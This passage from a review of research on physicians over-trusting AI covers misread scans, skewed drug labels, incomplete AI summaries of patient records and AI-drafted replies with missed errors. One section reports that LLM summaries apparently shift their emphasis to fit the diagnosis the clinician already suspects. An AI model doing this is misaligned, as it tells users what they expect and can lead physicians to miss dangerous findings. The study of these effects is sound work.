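The results may differ because the tasks differ. A reader can look at a marked artery and see whether it bulges, but a BI-RADS category sums up a whole examination and gives the reader no particular spot to check. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may also have made the senior readers less careful. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, so the difference could also be due to chance. Experience reduces the risk in both studies, but the mammography results are bad enough that a senior reader's signature can't be taken as proof that someone checked the AI's suggestion.

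A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, reaches a similar conclusion from a mammography experiment of this kind. Hospitals often assume that a reader and an AI will catch each other's errors, but the societies note that recent studies cast doubt on this.

An experienced reader can disagree with a wrong suggestion, but when the AI overlooks a cancer, there is no suggestion to question. Taib and colleagues (2026) studied this omission error with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, whose eye movements they tracked. Sánchez reports that the readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the same readers worked both with and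 without AI, the researchers could measure the loss against the readers' own unaided performance, which was not possible in the 2023 experiment. The size of the loss in ordinary screening remains unknown because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with difficult examples.

Physicians made both kinds of error with older software. Electrocardiographs have printed a computer's interpretation above the heart tracing for decades. In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti tested 30 internal medicine residents, who agreed with a wrong interpretation about two-thirds of the time when it was printed on the tracing and reached the same interpretation about a third of the time when it wasn't. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that mammogram readers using older detection software found fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers working without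 it. These programs gave a few words or a mark on an image, so automation bias doesn't require fluent prose, though fluent prose may add to it.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In these experiments the physicians never learned what happened to the patient. In practice they often do, and they might stop trusting a bad tool as they see its predictions fail. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

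Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, deciding for each one whether to give a drug that was still under development. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician saw the label before deciding and learned immediately afterward whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative, because both groups responded identically to the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

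In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between these percentages, 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients given the drug | Mean effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
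|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients far more often and concluded that the drug worked better in them. In the first experiment, their own treatment decisions made the false label look true. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. This difference arose only because fewer patients in the second group got the drug, but a rough count of recoveries would seem to confirm the AI's prediction. To find the error, physicians had to compare only the treated patients in each group, and 70% of these recovered in both.

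That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where treatment made no difference to recovery. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them would have recovered anyway. The physicians had evidence that the drug was useless but still rated its effectiveness well above zero for both groups.

Some of that overrating may have little to do with AI. A physician who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would answer 70 in both experiments, close to the ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients. Physicians who answered this way would have neglected the untreated patients, a common mistake in judging any treatment. But that mistake can't explain why physicians rated the same drug about 20 points lower for patients labeled "lowly sensitive".

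In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average after seeing all 60 outcomes. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions. A hospital survey of excessive trust in AI would therefore not have identified the physicians most influenced by the labels.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease because it was invented, and nobody told them whether the classification had been tested. Physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and many would assume that a tool they were given worked. The study also relied on participants' own word that they were physicians. An earlier experiment with lay people produced the same pattern, even though it didn't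 present the classification as an AI's. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection therefore applies here too, since a false label from any source might have had the same effect.

Learning is harder in real clinics. Outcomes appear weeks later or at another hospital, and a physician may treat only a few patients with a given condition in a year. When an AI's label leads a physician to withhold a drug, the physician never learns whether that patient would have responded. A hospital can pool its records and compare outcomes among treated patients with each label, adjusting for how ill they were, but an individual physician rarely sees enough patients to do this.

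### Applying the results to a real clinic

Planted errors are far more common than real ones. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half the cases shown to one group, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the warm-up. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with a real model. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted the error and lost accuracy, which is 10% of the wrong predictions and 0.2% of all observations. The 10% is not comparable with the mammography figures, since some pathologists may have been wrong before they saw the prediction.

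Total harm depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, they would score about 62% overall, 18 points lower than with only right suggestions. If a tool in the clinic were wrong only 2% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would score about 78.5%, a drop of about one point. Quoting the experimental drop as the expected harm from a deployed tool therefore greatly exaggerates that harm.

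These experiments may also underestimate susceptibility, because participants who see an error in every second or third case have good reason to become wary, while a physician who sees one after 200 sound replies has had no such warning. No experiment described here varied the error rate to measure how it affects the share of errors physicians catch, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

The absence of a real patient could bias the results either way. Physicians may take less care when nobody can come to harm, but they also work without interruptions, with the relevant facts on one page and enough time to read them. Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affected pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Hurried experts abandoned right judgements for wrong advice about as often as unhurried ones, but the hurried experts' estimates were further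 from the truth. This suggests that rushed physicians might make larger mistakes in the clinic, even if they don't make more of them. Physicians reading a vignette also can't examine the patient or repeat a blood test, which is often how they discover in practice that a suggestion is wrong.

Small samples limit what any one trial can show. The *Trust or Verify?* protocol lists 50 participants, but the published results cover 44. The 22 physicians who received planted errors each met the same three, for a total of 66 encounters, and in some of those the physician never opened the advice. If one of the three errors was unusually persuasive, it could account for much of the drop, and adding more physicians would not solve that problem. A larger trial also needs more errors of different kinds, including omissions.

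Errors that researchers write may also differ from those a model makes. A planted diagnosis might clash with the surrounding text, making it easier to spot, or researchers might have made it especially convincing. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* avoided this problem by using a model's own imperfect advice in complex cases where the model performed poorly. But physicians also found these cases hard without advice, so their failure to correct the model may reflect the difficulty of the case more than undue trust.

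Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, and it's natural to ask whether the trial in Pakistan is already out of date. The planted errors came from the researchers, so a better model would not have removed them. What a better model changes is how often such errors occur in practice. The number that affect decisions depends on two rates:

errors followed = suggestions made × share that are wrong × share of wrong suggestions that physicians follow

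Suppose a model makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and physicians follow half of the wrong ones, or 25. A new model makes only 10 wrong suggestions. If physicians still follow half, they follow five. If they have relaxed and follow 80%, they follow eight. Patients are much safer in both cases, even though physicians in the second have become worse at catching errors. In this example, any model that makes fewer than 25 errors is an improvement even if physicians stop checking altogether, provided its errors are no more serious.

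A modest improvement in a model's accuracy can still leave patients slightly worse off if physicians follow a larger share of its wrong suggestions. If the new model makes 40 wrong suggestions instead of 50, but physicians follow 70% of them instead of 50%, the number of errors followed rises from 25 to 28.

Physicians are likely to catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, because a reliable tool makes them less vigilant and because improvement probably removes the obvious blunders first, leaving mistakes that look like competent advice. Chanda and colleagues found a large difference between obvious and plausible errors within a single tool, CORA. When physicians judged that none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own right answer 92% of the time, compared with 35% when at least one source seemed to support it. These percentages are based on few cases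 of wrong advice, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The share could also rise, for instance if a new model clearly marked its uncertain answers and physicians spent their time on those. A hospital can't tell from a vendor's accuracy figures how the share has changed, so after an upgrade it would have to test its physicians again, with planted errors that resemble the new model's mistakes.

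## Checking AI-prepared summaries of the patient's record

Researchers in those trials deliberately gave physicians false advice, which a physician could have caught by comparing it with the case. But an AI summary of a patient's record can lead a physician to order the wrong test even when every sentence in it is true.

In an invented record, a 62-year-old man has been breathless for four days, and his oxygen level is slightly low. He has had heart failure since 2021. Surgeons replaced his left knee three weeks ago, and he has gained two kilograms since then. Yesterday his physiotherapist wrote that his left calf was swollen, "probably from the operation". The two summaries below are also invented, and both are accurate.

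| Invented summary of the same record | Test it points to |
|---|---|
| A. 62-year-old man with heart failure since 2021, breathless for four days. Weight up 2 kg in three weeks. Oxygen slightly low. Past surgery: knee replacement. | Heart ultrasound, to see whether the heart failure is worse |
| B. 62-year-old man, breathless for four days, three weeks after a left knee replacement. Left calf swollen yesterday. Oxygen slightly low. History of heart failure. | CT scan of the chest, to look for a clot in the lung |

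Summary A omits the swollen calf and the date of the operation, the two facts that most suggest a clot. Summary B omits the weight gain, which suggests that the man's heart failure is making him retain fluid. Each also opens with the history that favours one explanation and leaves the rest until the end. A summary can also mislead by sounding too certain. The swelling did come after the operation, but the phrase "postoperative calf swelling" would imply that someone had established the cause, when the physiotherapist was only guessing.

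A physician who checks summary A against the record will find nothing to correct, as with the "slightly low" haemoglobin in the first example. But here the physician could miss a potentially fatal clot.

### The argument of Goodman, Yi and Morgan

In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that a summary's length, organisation and tone can influence a clinician's interpretation and later decisions (Healthcare Innovation, *Researchers*, 2024). At the time, people broadly agreed only that summaries should be accurate and concise, a standard that both summaries of the breathless man meet.

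Goodman and her co-authors used ChatGPT to summarise a small set of discharge documents. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, the same prompt and documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the history. LLMs choose their words partly by chance, so a physician who asked twice might get two different summaries.

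They were also concerned about sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tailor their output to what the user seems to expect. When they asked for a summary of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, it differed in clinically important ways depending on whether the concern was a heart attack or pneumonia. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) quotes their warning that such summaries could emphasise facts that fit the clinician's existing suspicion and so encourage confirmation bias. The summary would seem to give independent support for the physician's hunch, even though the hunch had shaped it.

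Some tailoring of summaries to the physician's question is useful. A cardiologist who asks about chest pain doesn't want ten years of foot complaints. But tailoring is harmful when it removes evidence against the diagnosis the physician suspects. A hospital could test for this by requesting two summaries of the same record, each with a different suspected diagnosis in the prompt, and checking whether each summary includes the findings that count against that diagnosis.

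Small errors in a summary can also change a physician's decision. In one example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the LLM's summary added "fever". Fever completes the textbook picture of pneumonia, so a physician has little reason to question it.

The *JAMA* article called for clinical testing before wide release and for standards that include tests for sycophancy and for small but clinically important errors. It doubted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require this, because summaries consist of general language rather than specific predictions, so many LLMs that write them could avoid regulation as medical devices. It asked the FDA to clarify that some requests make an LLM a medical device, such as a request to summarise the history relevant to a patient's risk of heart failure.

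They gave examples showing that summaries vary, but did not test whether this variation changes physicians' decisions. They called for clinical studies to find out.

### How often summaries are wrong

Studies of real summaries mostly count omissions and hallucinations (statements the record does not support). Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians at UC San Diego Health to try a summary tool built into their Epic electronic record system, and analysed their written comments on 147 summaries. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had reviewers look for errors in 100 summaries written by GPT-4. *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (Stanford, 2026) describes a ten-week pilot at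 Stanford in which physicians received AI drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay, and gave feedback on 100 of them.

| Study | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Chart summaries, Kahl and colleagues | 46 comments | 5 comments, including other factual errors |
| Emergency visits, Williams and colleagues | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
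| Hospital stays, Stanford | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries, plus inaccuracies in 20% |

The San Diego figures come from physicians' comments on whatever they noticed. Nobody checked every summary against the record, so the figures are not error rates. Some omissions occurred because the tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), so it sometimes summarised just two notes. Newer models can handle far more text. But physicians also reported that summaries left out facts that were in the notes the tool had summarised, and a larger limit alone would not fix that.

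One of the five comments on factual errors concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Kahl and colleagues report that the summary said "severe" instead of "moderate", but the physician wrote, in the comment they reproduce, that the cardiology note said "severe" and the summary "moderate". The comment is the more direct evidence. If it is right, the error could delay a valve replacement the patient needs, whereas the reverse error could lead to an unnecessary one.

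The 42% hallucination rate for emergency summaries is probably higher than it would be in live use. In 15 of the hallucinations that Williams and colleagues counted, GPT-4 had filled in words that were missing from the redacted notes. A hospital's own tool would normally work from complete notes.

The Stanford pilot is closer to ordinary care. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that it covered 384 discharges and that physicians used AI text in 57% of their final summaries. Of the 100 drafts with feedback, physicians judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if left unedited and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft mentioned that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drug was only preventive, for an unrelated condition.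 A physician who took over the patient's care could have concluded that the infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

According to the pilot's published paper, physicians could identify the omissions when they reviewed the drafts. But the count of omissions includes only those they noticed and reported, so it cannot show how many they missed. They also gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and only 12 of the 165 they did not use, so the sample may leave out many of the worst drafts. The reported omissions included competing diagnoses, diagnostic uncertainty and details that deserved more emphasis, all kinds of omission that worried Goodman, Yi and Morgan.

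The true number of omissions may be much higher. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) generated hospital-course summaries for 25 admissions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that Stanford's pilot also used. Software then suggested ten possible omissions in each summary, and two clinicians checked them against the notes. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed by at least one clinician. This figure is only loosely comparable with the pilot's because the prompts differed and each suggestion came with an AI-written explanation, which may have persuaded the clinicians. Still, physicians evidently recognise more omissions when these are pointed out to them than they report unprompted.

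Error rates also depend on whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 450 notes with an omission rate of 3.45% per sentence. At that rate, if omissions occur at random, a set of 20 sentences has about a 50% chance of containing at least one.

Physicians make mistakes in summaries too. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o with those that emergency physicians had written for the same 99 visits. Twenty-one emergency physicians rated the pairs without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, the AI summaries scored 4.18 for accuracy and 3.69 for completeness, while the physicians' scored 3.40 and 3.25. Raters preferred the AI summary in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. The method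 may have favoured the AI, because raters checked both summaries against only the notes available to GPT-4o and could not confirm anything a physician had learned at the bedside.

GPT-4o also chose which notes to read, based on their titles and the complaint the triage nurse had entered. It requested an earlier electrocardiogram report for all 12 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, but for none of the 23 with abdominal pain. That is usually sensible, but a heart attack sometimes causes upper abdominal pain, and an earlier electrocardiogram can then help a physician interpret the new one. The complaint entered at triage can therefore determine what the summary omits.

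### Whether physicians notice, and whether their decisions change

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the source text and highlight important information that was missing. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, spending about 11 minutes on each review. A physician in a busy clinic has less time, and nobody has told them that something is missing. But omissions may not be harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study with planted errors in which reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

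Hallucinations can remain in AI-prepared summaries after physicians edit them. In an experiment led by William Small of NYU Langone, ten resident physicians edited hospital-course summaries from 100 admissions without knowing whether an LLM or a physician had written them. The residents had ten minutes to review the record and three to edit, according to a commentary on the experiment, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025). The residents changed 32% of the characters in the LLM summaries and 45% in the physicians'. Senior physicians then rated the edited LLM summaries as more complete, but found more hallucinations in them.

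In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), Small warns that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. The residents didn't know which summaries an LLM had written, so trust in AI itself is unlikely to explain why they left hallucinations in. Fluent prose, the three-minute limit or unfamiliarity with the patients might explain it.

The best evidence that summaries affect decisions favours them. In *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 93 physicians in Norway to one of three versions of a digital record. The first had notes from a single source, the second had notes from several sources, and the third, called DigiTeam, added summaries and visual displays to notes from several sources. Each physician wrote a case summary and a care plan for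 three complex patients, and the researchers scored both against criteria drawn from experts.

Extra notes alone made no clear difference to scores (0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −2.3 to 3.3). Scores were 6.5 points higher with DigiTeam than with notes from several sources alone (3.2 to 9.8), and physicians took no longer. The way a tool presents a record can therefore change what physicians write, though the combined score does not show how much of the gain was in the care plans. The trial has not yet passed peer review, and its abstract does not describe the summaries as AI-generated. It also compared having summaries with having none, so it can't show what happens when a summary is slanted or incomplete.

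A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), registered as NCT07438743, is unlikely to settle the question. The plan was to give half of 284 outpatient physicians access to Epic's summary tool for 90 days, according to the trial record on Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials. The primary outcome is the physicians' workload when preparing for visits, and the secondary outcomes include time spent in the chart and satisfaction. The trial was due to finish on 1 May 2026, but PubMed does not yet list any results. According to the record, the tool summarises and "does not provide clinical decision support". Goodman, Yi and Morgan consider that distinction too generous to some summaries.

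Much of the concern is therefore still an inference. Researchers have measured omissions in AI summaries and shown that physicians overlook many of them. The claim that a slanted summary leads physicians to order the wrong test rests on older research into framing and on trials that planted false advice. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* reports that clinicians also worried that AI summaries would anchor clinical reasoning, but the study did not measure whether they do. None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would give physicians the breathless man's full record with either summary A or summary B and count how many order the CT scan.

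### Checks that can reveal an omission

The most common safeguard is a link from each statement to the note it came from. Stanford's tool, described in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), drafts a summary from the admission note and the latest progress note, then works through the other progress notes in date order. It tags each statement it adds with the source note. At the end, it checks the summary for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations.

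Links make it quick to check a statement such as "moderate aortic stenosis". They are much less useful for finding omissions, because a fact that isn't in the summary has no link. The pilot results fit this pattern, with hallucinations in 2% of the drafts and omissions in 25%. But the pilot had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the links contributed. A physician who opens a linked note may still come across a missing fact nearby. In the invented case, a link from "knee replacement" in summary A would lead to the operation note and its date, but not to the physiotherapist's note about the calf.

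Other software searches the record for facts that the summary lacks. Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, marks source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. When the clinicians in their study could see these marks, 79.0% of omissions were either marked by the software or highlighted by a clinician, up from 50.4%. But the share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance, and they highlighted only about half of the omissions that CARE had marked. An automated check of the edited summaries found that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without CARE.

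Such tools can also produce too many flags. On hospital-course summaries, CARE marked 62% of the source sentences, which still leaves the physician with much of the source text to read. *OmitEHR* offers a shorter list by learning which facts clinicians included in past summaries. In the test by Lin and colleagues, at least one clinician agreed with slightly more than half of its ten suggestions per summary. A tool trained this way may also reproduce clinicians' bad habits, since it will tend to ignore any fact they routinely left out.

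When a summary always lists the same items, physicians can spot some omissions without a second tool to detect them. For example, if the summary for a breathless patient always has a line for recent surgery and another for leg swelling, a physician who sees a blank line knows to check the record. The software should fill such a line with "not found" rather than "none", because the patient may have a swollen leg that the software did not find in the notes.

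In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) used software that searched patients' earlier notes for a fixed list of items about heart failure, then summarized what it found with source references. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes with the record alone and sometimes with the summary as well. Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When physicians had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so least often, 27.6% of the time, when asked about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs.

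This is encouraging, because physicians skipped the record for most questions without a measurable loss of accuracy. But with eight physicians, a modest loss could go undetected, and answering questions about a chart is easier than deciding on treatment. The physicians also knew from the questions what to look for, as they would with a checklist. No group had an ordinary summary, so the study can't show whether the list or the references made any difference.

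A fixed list also has to suit the patient's current problem. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions in San Diego arose because the tool used one prompt for every department, although emergency physicians and family physicians need different facts. A list for heart failure might include the breathless man's weight gain but would probably omit a swollen calf, while a list for breathlessness should include both.

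## Checking AI-drafted replies to patients

A mistake in an AI-drafted reply can go straight to the patient, whereas a mistake in a summary harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it. The patient may act on the reply the same evening and usually has no way to check it.

The software writes the draft before the clinician opens the message. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023. When a message arrived, one model classified it as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply from a prompt specific to that category, which included the message, selected facts from the record such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the message and draft together, chose "start with draft" or "start blank reply", and then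 edited the draft or wrote a new reply before sending it.

A draft can account for only the patient information included in the prompt. If the tired woman on apixaban last saw her physician about a sore knee, a draft based on the note from that visit might not account for her falling haemoglobin.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at a Dutch university hospital, where clinicians had to review a draft before sending it. That rule prevents a one-click reply, but it can't ensure that the clinician reads the draft carefully.

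### How drafts changed oncologists' replies

The first evidence that drafts change the clinical content of replies came from a simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, used GPT-4 to write 100 scenarios, each with a question from a patient with cancer, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions without AI help, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until the drafts were fit to send. Each oncologist handled 26 scenarios, so some scenarios had two sets of replies.

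The replies physicians wrote themselves averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other physicians sorted the content into ten categories. Compared with the physicians' own replies, GPT-4's drafts less often told the patient to come in, whether urgently or not, and less often said what the clinician would do next. They more often explained the condition at length, suggested self-care and described what to do if things got worse. The edited drafts had much the same mix of content as the unedited ones.

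The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they had drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own.

Ordinary editing could also explain these results. Someone who edits a 169-word draft until it is acceptable will tend to leave harmless sentences in, and two people who edit the same draft will agree partly because they share its text. Leaving out an instruction such as "come in tomorrow" matters more than keeping a paragraph about skin care, because it changes the patient's care. The published comparison covers the mix of content across all the replies, so it doesn't show how often an oncologist left out an instruction that the same oncologist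 had given when writing without a draft, or whether the patients needed those instructions. The study is good evidence that drafts change what physicians write, but weaker evidence of automation bias.

The study's oncologists completed 156 surveys about the unedited drafts. In 11 of them (7.1%) the oncologist saw a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Together these make up 7.7% of the surveys, but the share of drafts could differ because 56 of the drafts had two raters. The 12 surveys could refer to as few as six drafts or as many as 12. They describe what might have happened if the drafts had been sent unedited, so they don't measure how often harmful replies were sent. According to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits.

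Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or poorly conveyed how urgent the problem was, and few got the medical facts wrong. Suppose a draft to the woman on apixaban explained that tiredness has many causes, recommended iron-rich food and offered an appointment in six weeks. Every sentence could be true, as in the misleading summary of the breathless man's record. A mistake about which foods contain iron could be corrected at the appointment, but a late appointment delays the chance to discover the bleeding. Medical examinations mostly test knowledge, so a model's score on them is a poor measure of this risk.

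### Four planted errors

The oncologists' drafts contained GPT-4's own mistakes, but in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues planted the errors. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts were flawed, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

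| Planted error | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled medication name | The medication list |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Current guidance |
| Failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's own message |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, dismissed as a stomach bug | The message about the child |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that occurs when the body has too little insulin. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so a reply about stomach viruses looks plausible. Like the draft about the blood clot, that reply had the wrong level of urgency, the most common fault Chen and colleagues found in harmful drafts.

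In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each received four flawed AI-drafted replies to patients and missed 66.6% of them on average, or about 53 of 80. Only one physician addressed all four errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct each error, and only five spotted the problem in the reply about a child.

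For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 physicians missed the error, and 35% to 45% of all the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the draft without any edits. For a typical draft, about five physicians made edits but left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would have counted these five as careful reviewers.

Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. This was partly reasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a physician who misses an error has no reason to lower the rating, so satisfaction ratings will be highest where physicians don't notice errors.

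In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani propose that software highlight critical passages such as medication names. This might have helped with the misspelled drug, but it would have done little for the child because the draft did not mention ketoacidosis.

The study had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies without drafts, and some physicians might have given outdated vaccination advice or overlooked the clot even without a draft. The patients were also fictitious, and a family physician who knew that a real child had diabetes would probably have read a message about vomiting differently. The two-thirds figure is best read as the share of errors that physicians missed in this simulation, and physicians in live clinics could miss more or fewer.

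### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

In the simulation, every message came with a draft for the physician to edit, but clinicians in live use often ignore the drafts. At Stanford, the 162 clinicians in the pilot chose "start with draft" for an average of 20% of the replies that had a draft available, with each clinician weighted equally. They used about 14% of all available drafts, an average of 8.6 out of 59.4 per clinician. Use varied by role, from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among primary care pharmacists.

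Other American health systems have reported similar figures. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. It lists one system where clinicians used 12% of drafts and another where use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined the physicians in the pilot. Clinicians at the second system used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

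The Dutch hospital seems to be an exception, since its clinicians started with the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58%. But in 302 of those 529, the reply they sent had less than a 10% word match with the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues think some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by accident. The other 227 replies, about a quarter of the 919, had a median overlap of 86% with the draft, so the clinicians tended either to discard a draft almost completely or to keep most of it.

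One exchange from the hospital concerned a patient with norovirus, a stomach infection, who was due to send in a stool sample. The draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician advised four weeks and added that a high result might call for further tests. The number of weeks is the part of the reply the patient will act on, although changing it from three to four is a trivial edit by word count.

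The researchers conclude from the adoption rate and the variation in editing that the drafts were safe to use in their hospital. Their data don't support that conclusion, because the researchers measured word counts and time but did not check the replies that clinicians sent for errors.

Neither hospital saved a significant amount of time. Dutch clinicians who kept much of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, against 157 for those who wrote their reply from scratch. The draft users wrote faster but spent 19 seconds longer before starting, 53 seconds against 34. Reading a typical 53-word draft takes about 13 seconds at an ordinary 240 words a minute, which leaves about six of the extra seconds for checking it before editing. This estimate is crude, because the two groups answered different messages and clinicians can also check while they edit, but it doesn't suggest that many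 clinicians went back to the record.

### The questions that drafts leave out

A physician who is unsure what is wrong will often reply with a question. LLM drafts seldom do this, according to a Dartmouth study by Seegmiller and colleagues. In that study, three small LLMs without special training wrote the drafts in this table.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | LLM drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
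| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |

The drafts usually offered an assessment and a plan based on what the patient had mentioned. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

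A physician who reads that draft must judge whether the advice about diet is sound and also realise that it's too early to give any. The first is much easier, because the advice is on the screen. Missing the second is an omission error like those with summaries, except that the missing fact isn't in the record either and has to come from the patient.

The gap between clinicians and LLMs may be smaller in ordinary practice than in the table. The table's figures for clinicians average three sets of replies. For two of those sets, the researchers paid clinicians to write ideal replies, guided by a list of themes that included questions about symptoms and medication. A tired physician with 30 messages left may ask fewer of these questions. When the researchers added the same list to the LLMs' prompt, the share of drafts with a question about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%, though 94% still contained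 an assessment.

Part of the difference is ordinary variation among clinicians. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another, they estimated that it would reduce the second clinician's editing by only 24%, compared with 26% for drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested. Physicians reasonably disagree about whether to include a backup plan or how much to explain, but leaving out a question about pregnancy is harder to defend as a matter of style.

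Dartmouth's news release describes a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies, and it mentions 146,000 conversations. The study used almost all of these real conversations to train models, and its main comparisons used test sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. According to the paper, the hospital did not use the models to answer live messages, so the study shows what the drafts lacked but not how often physicians would have noticed.

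### Whether selective use protects patients

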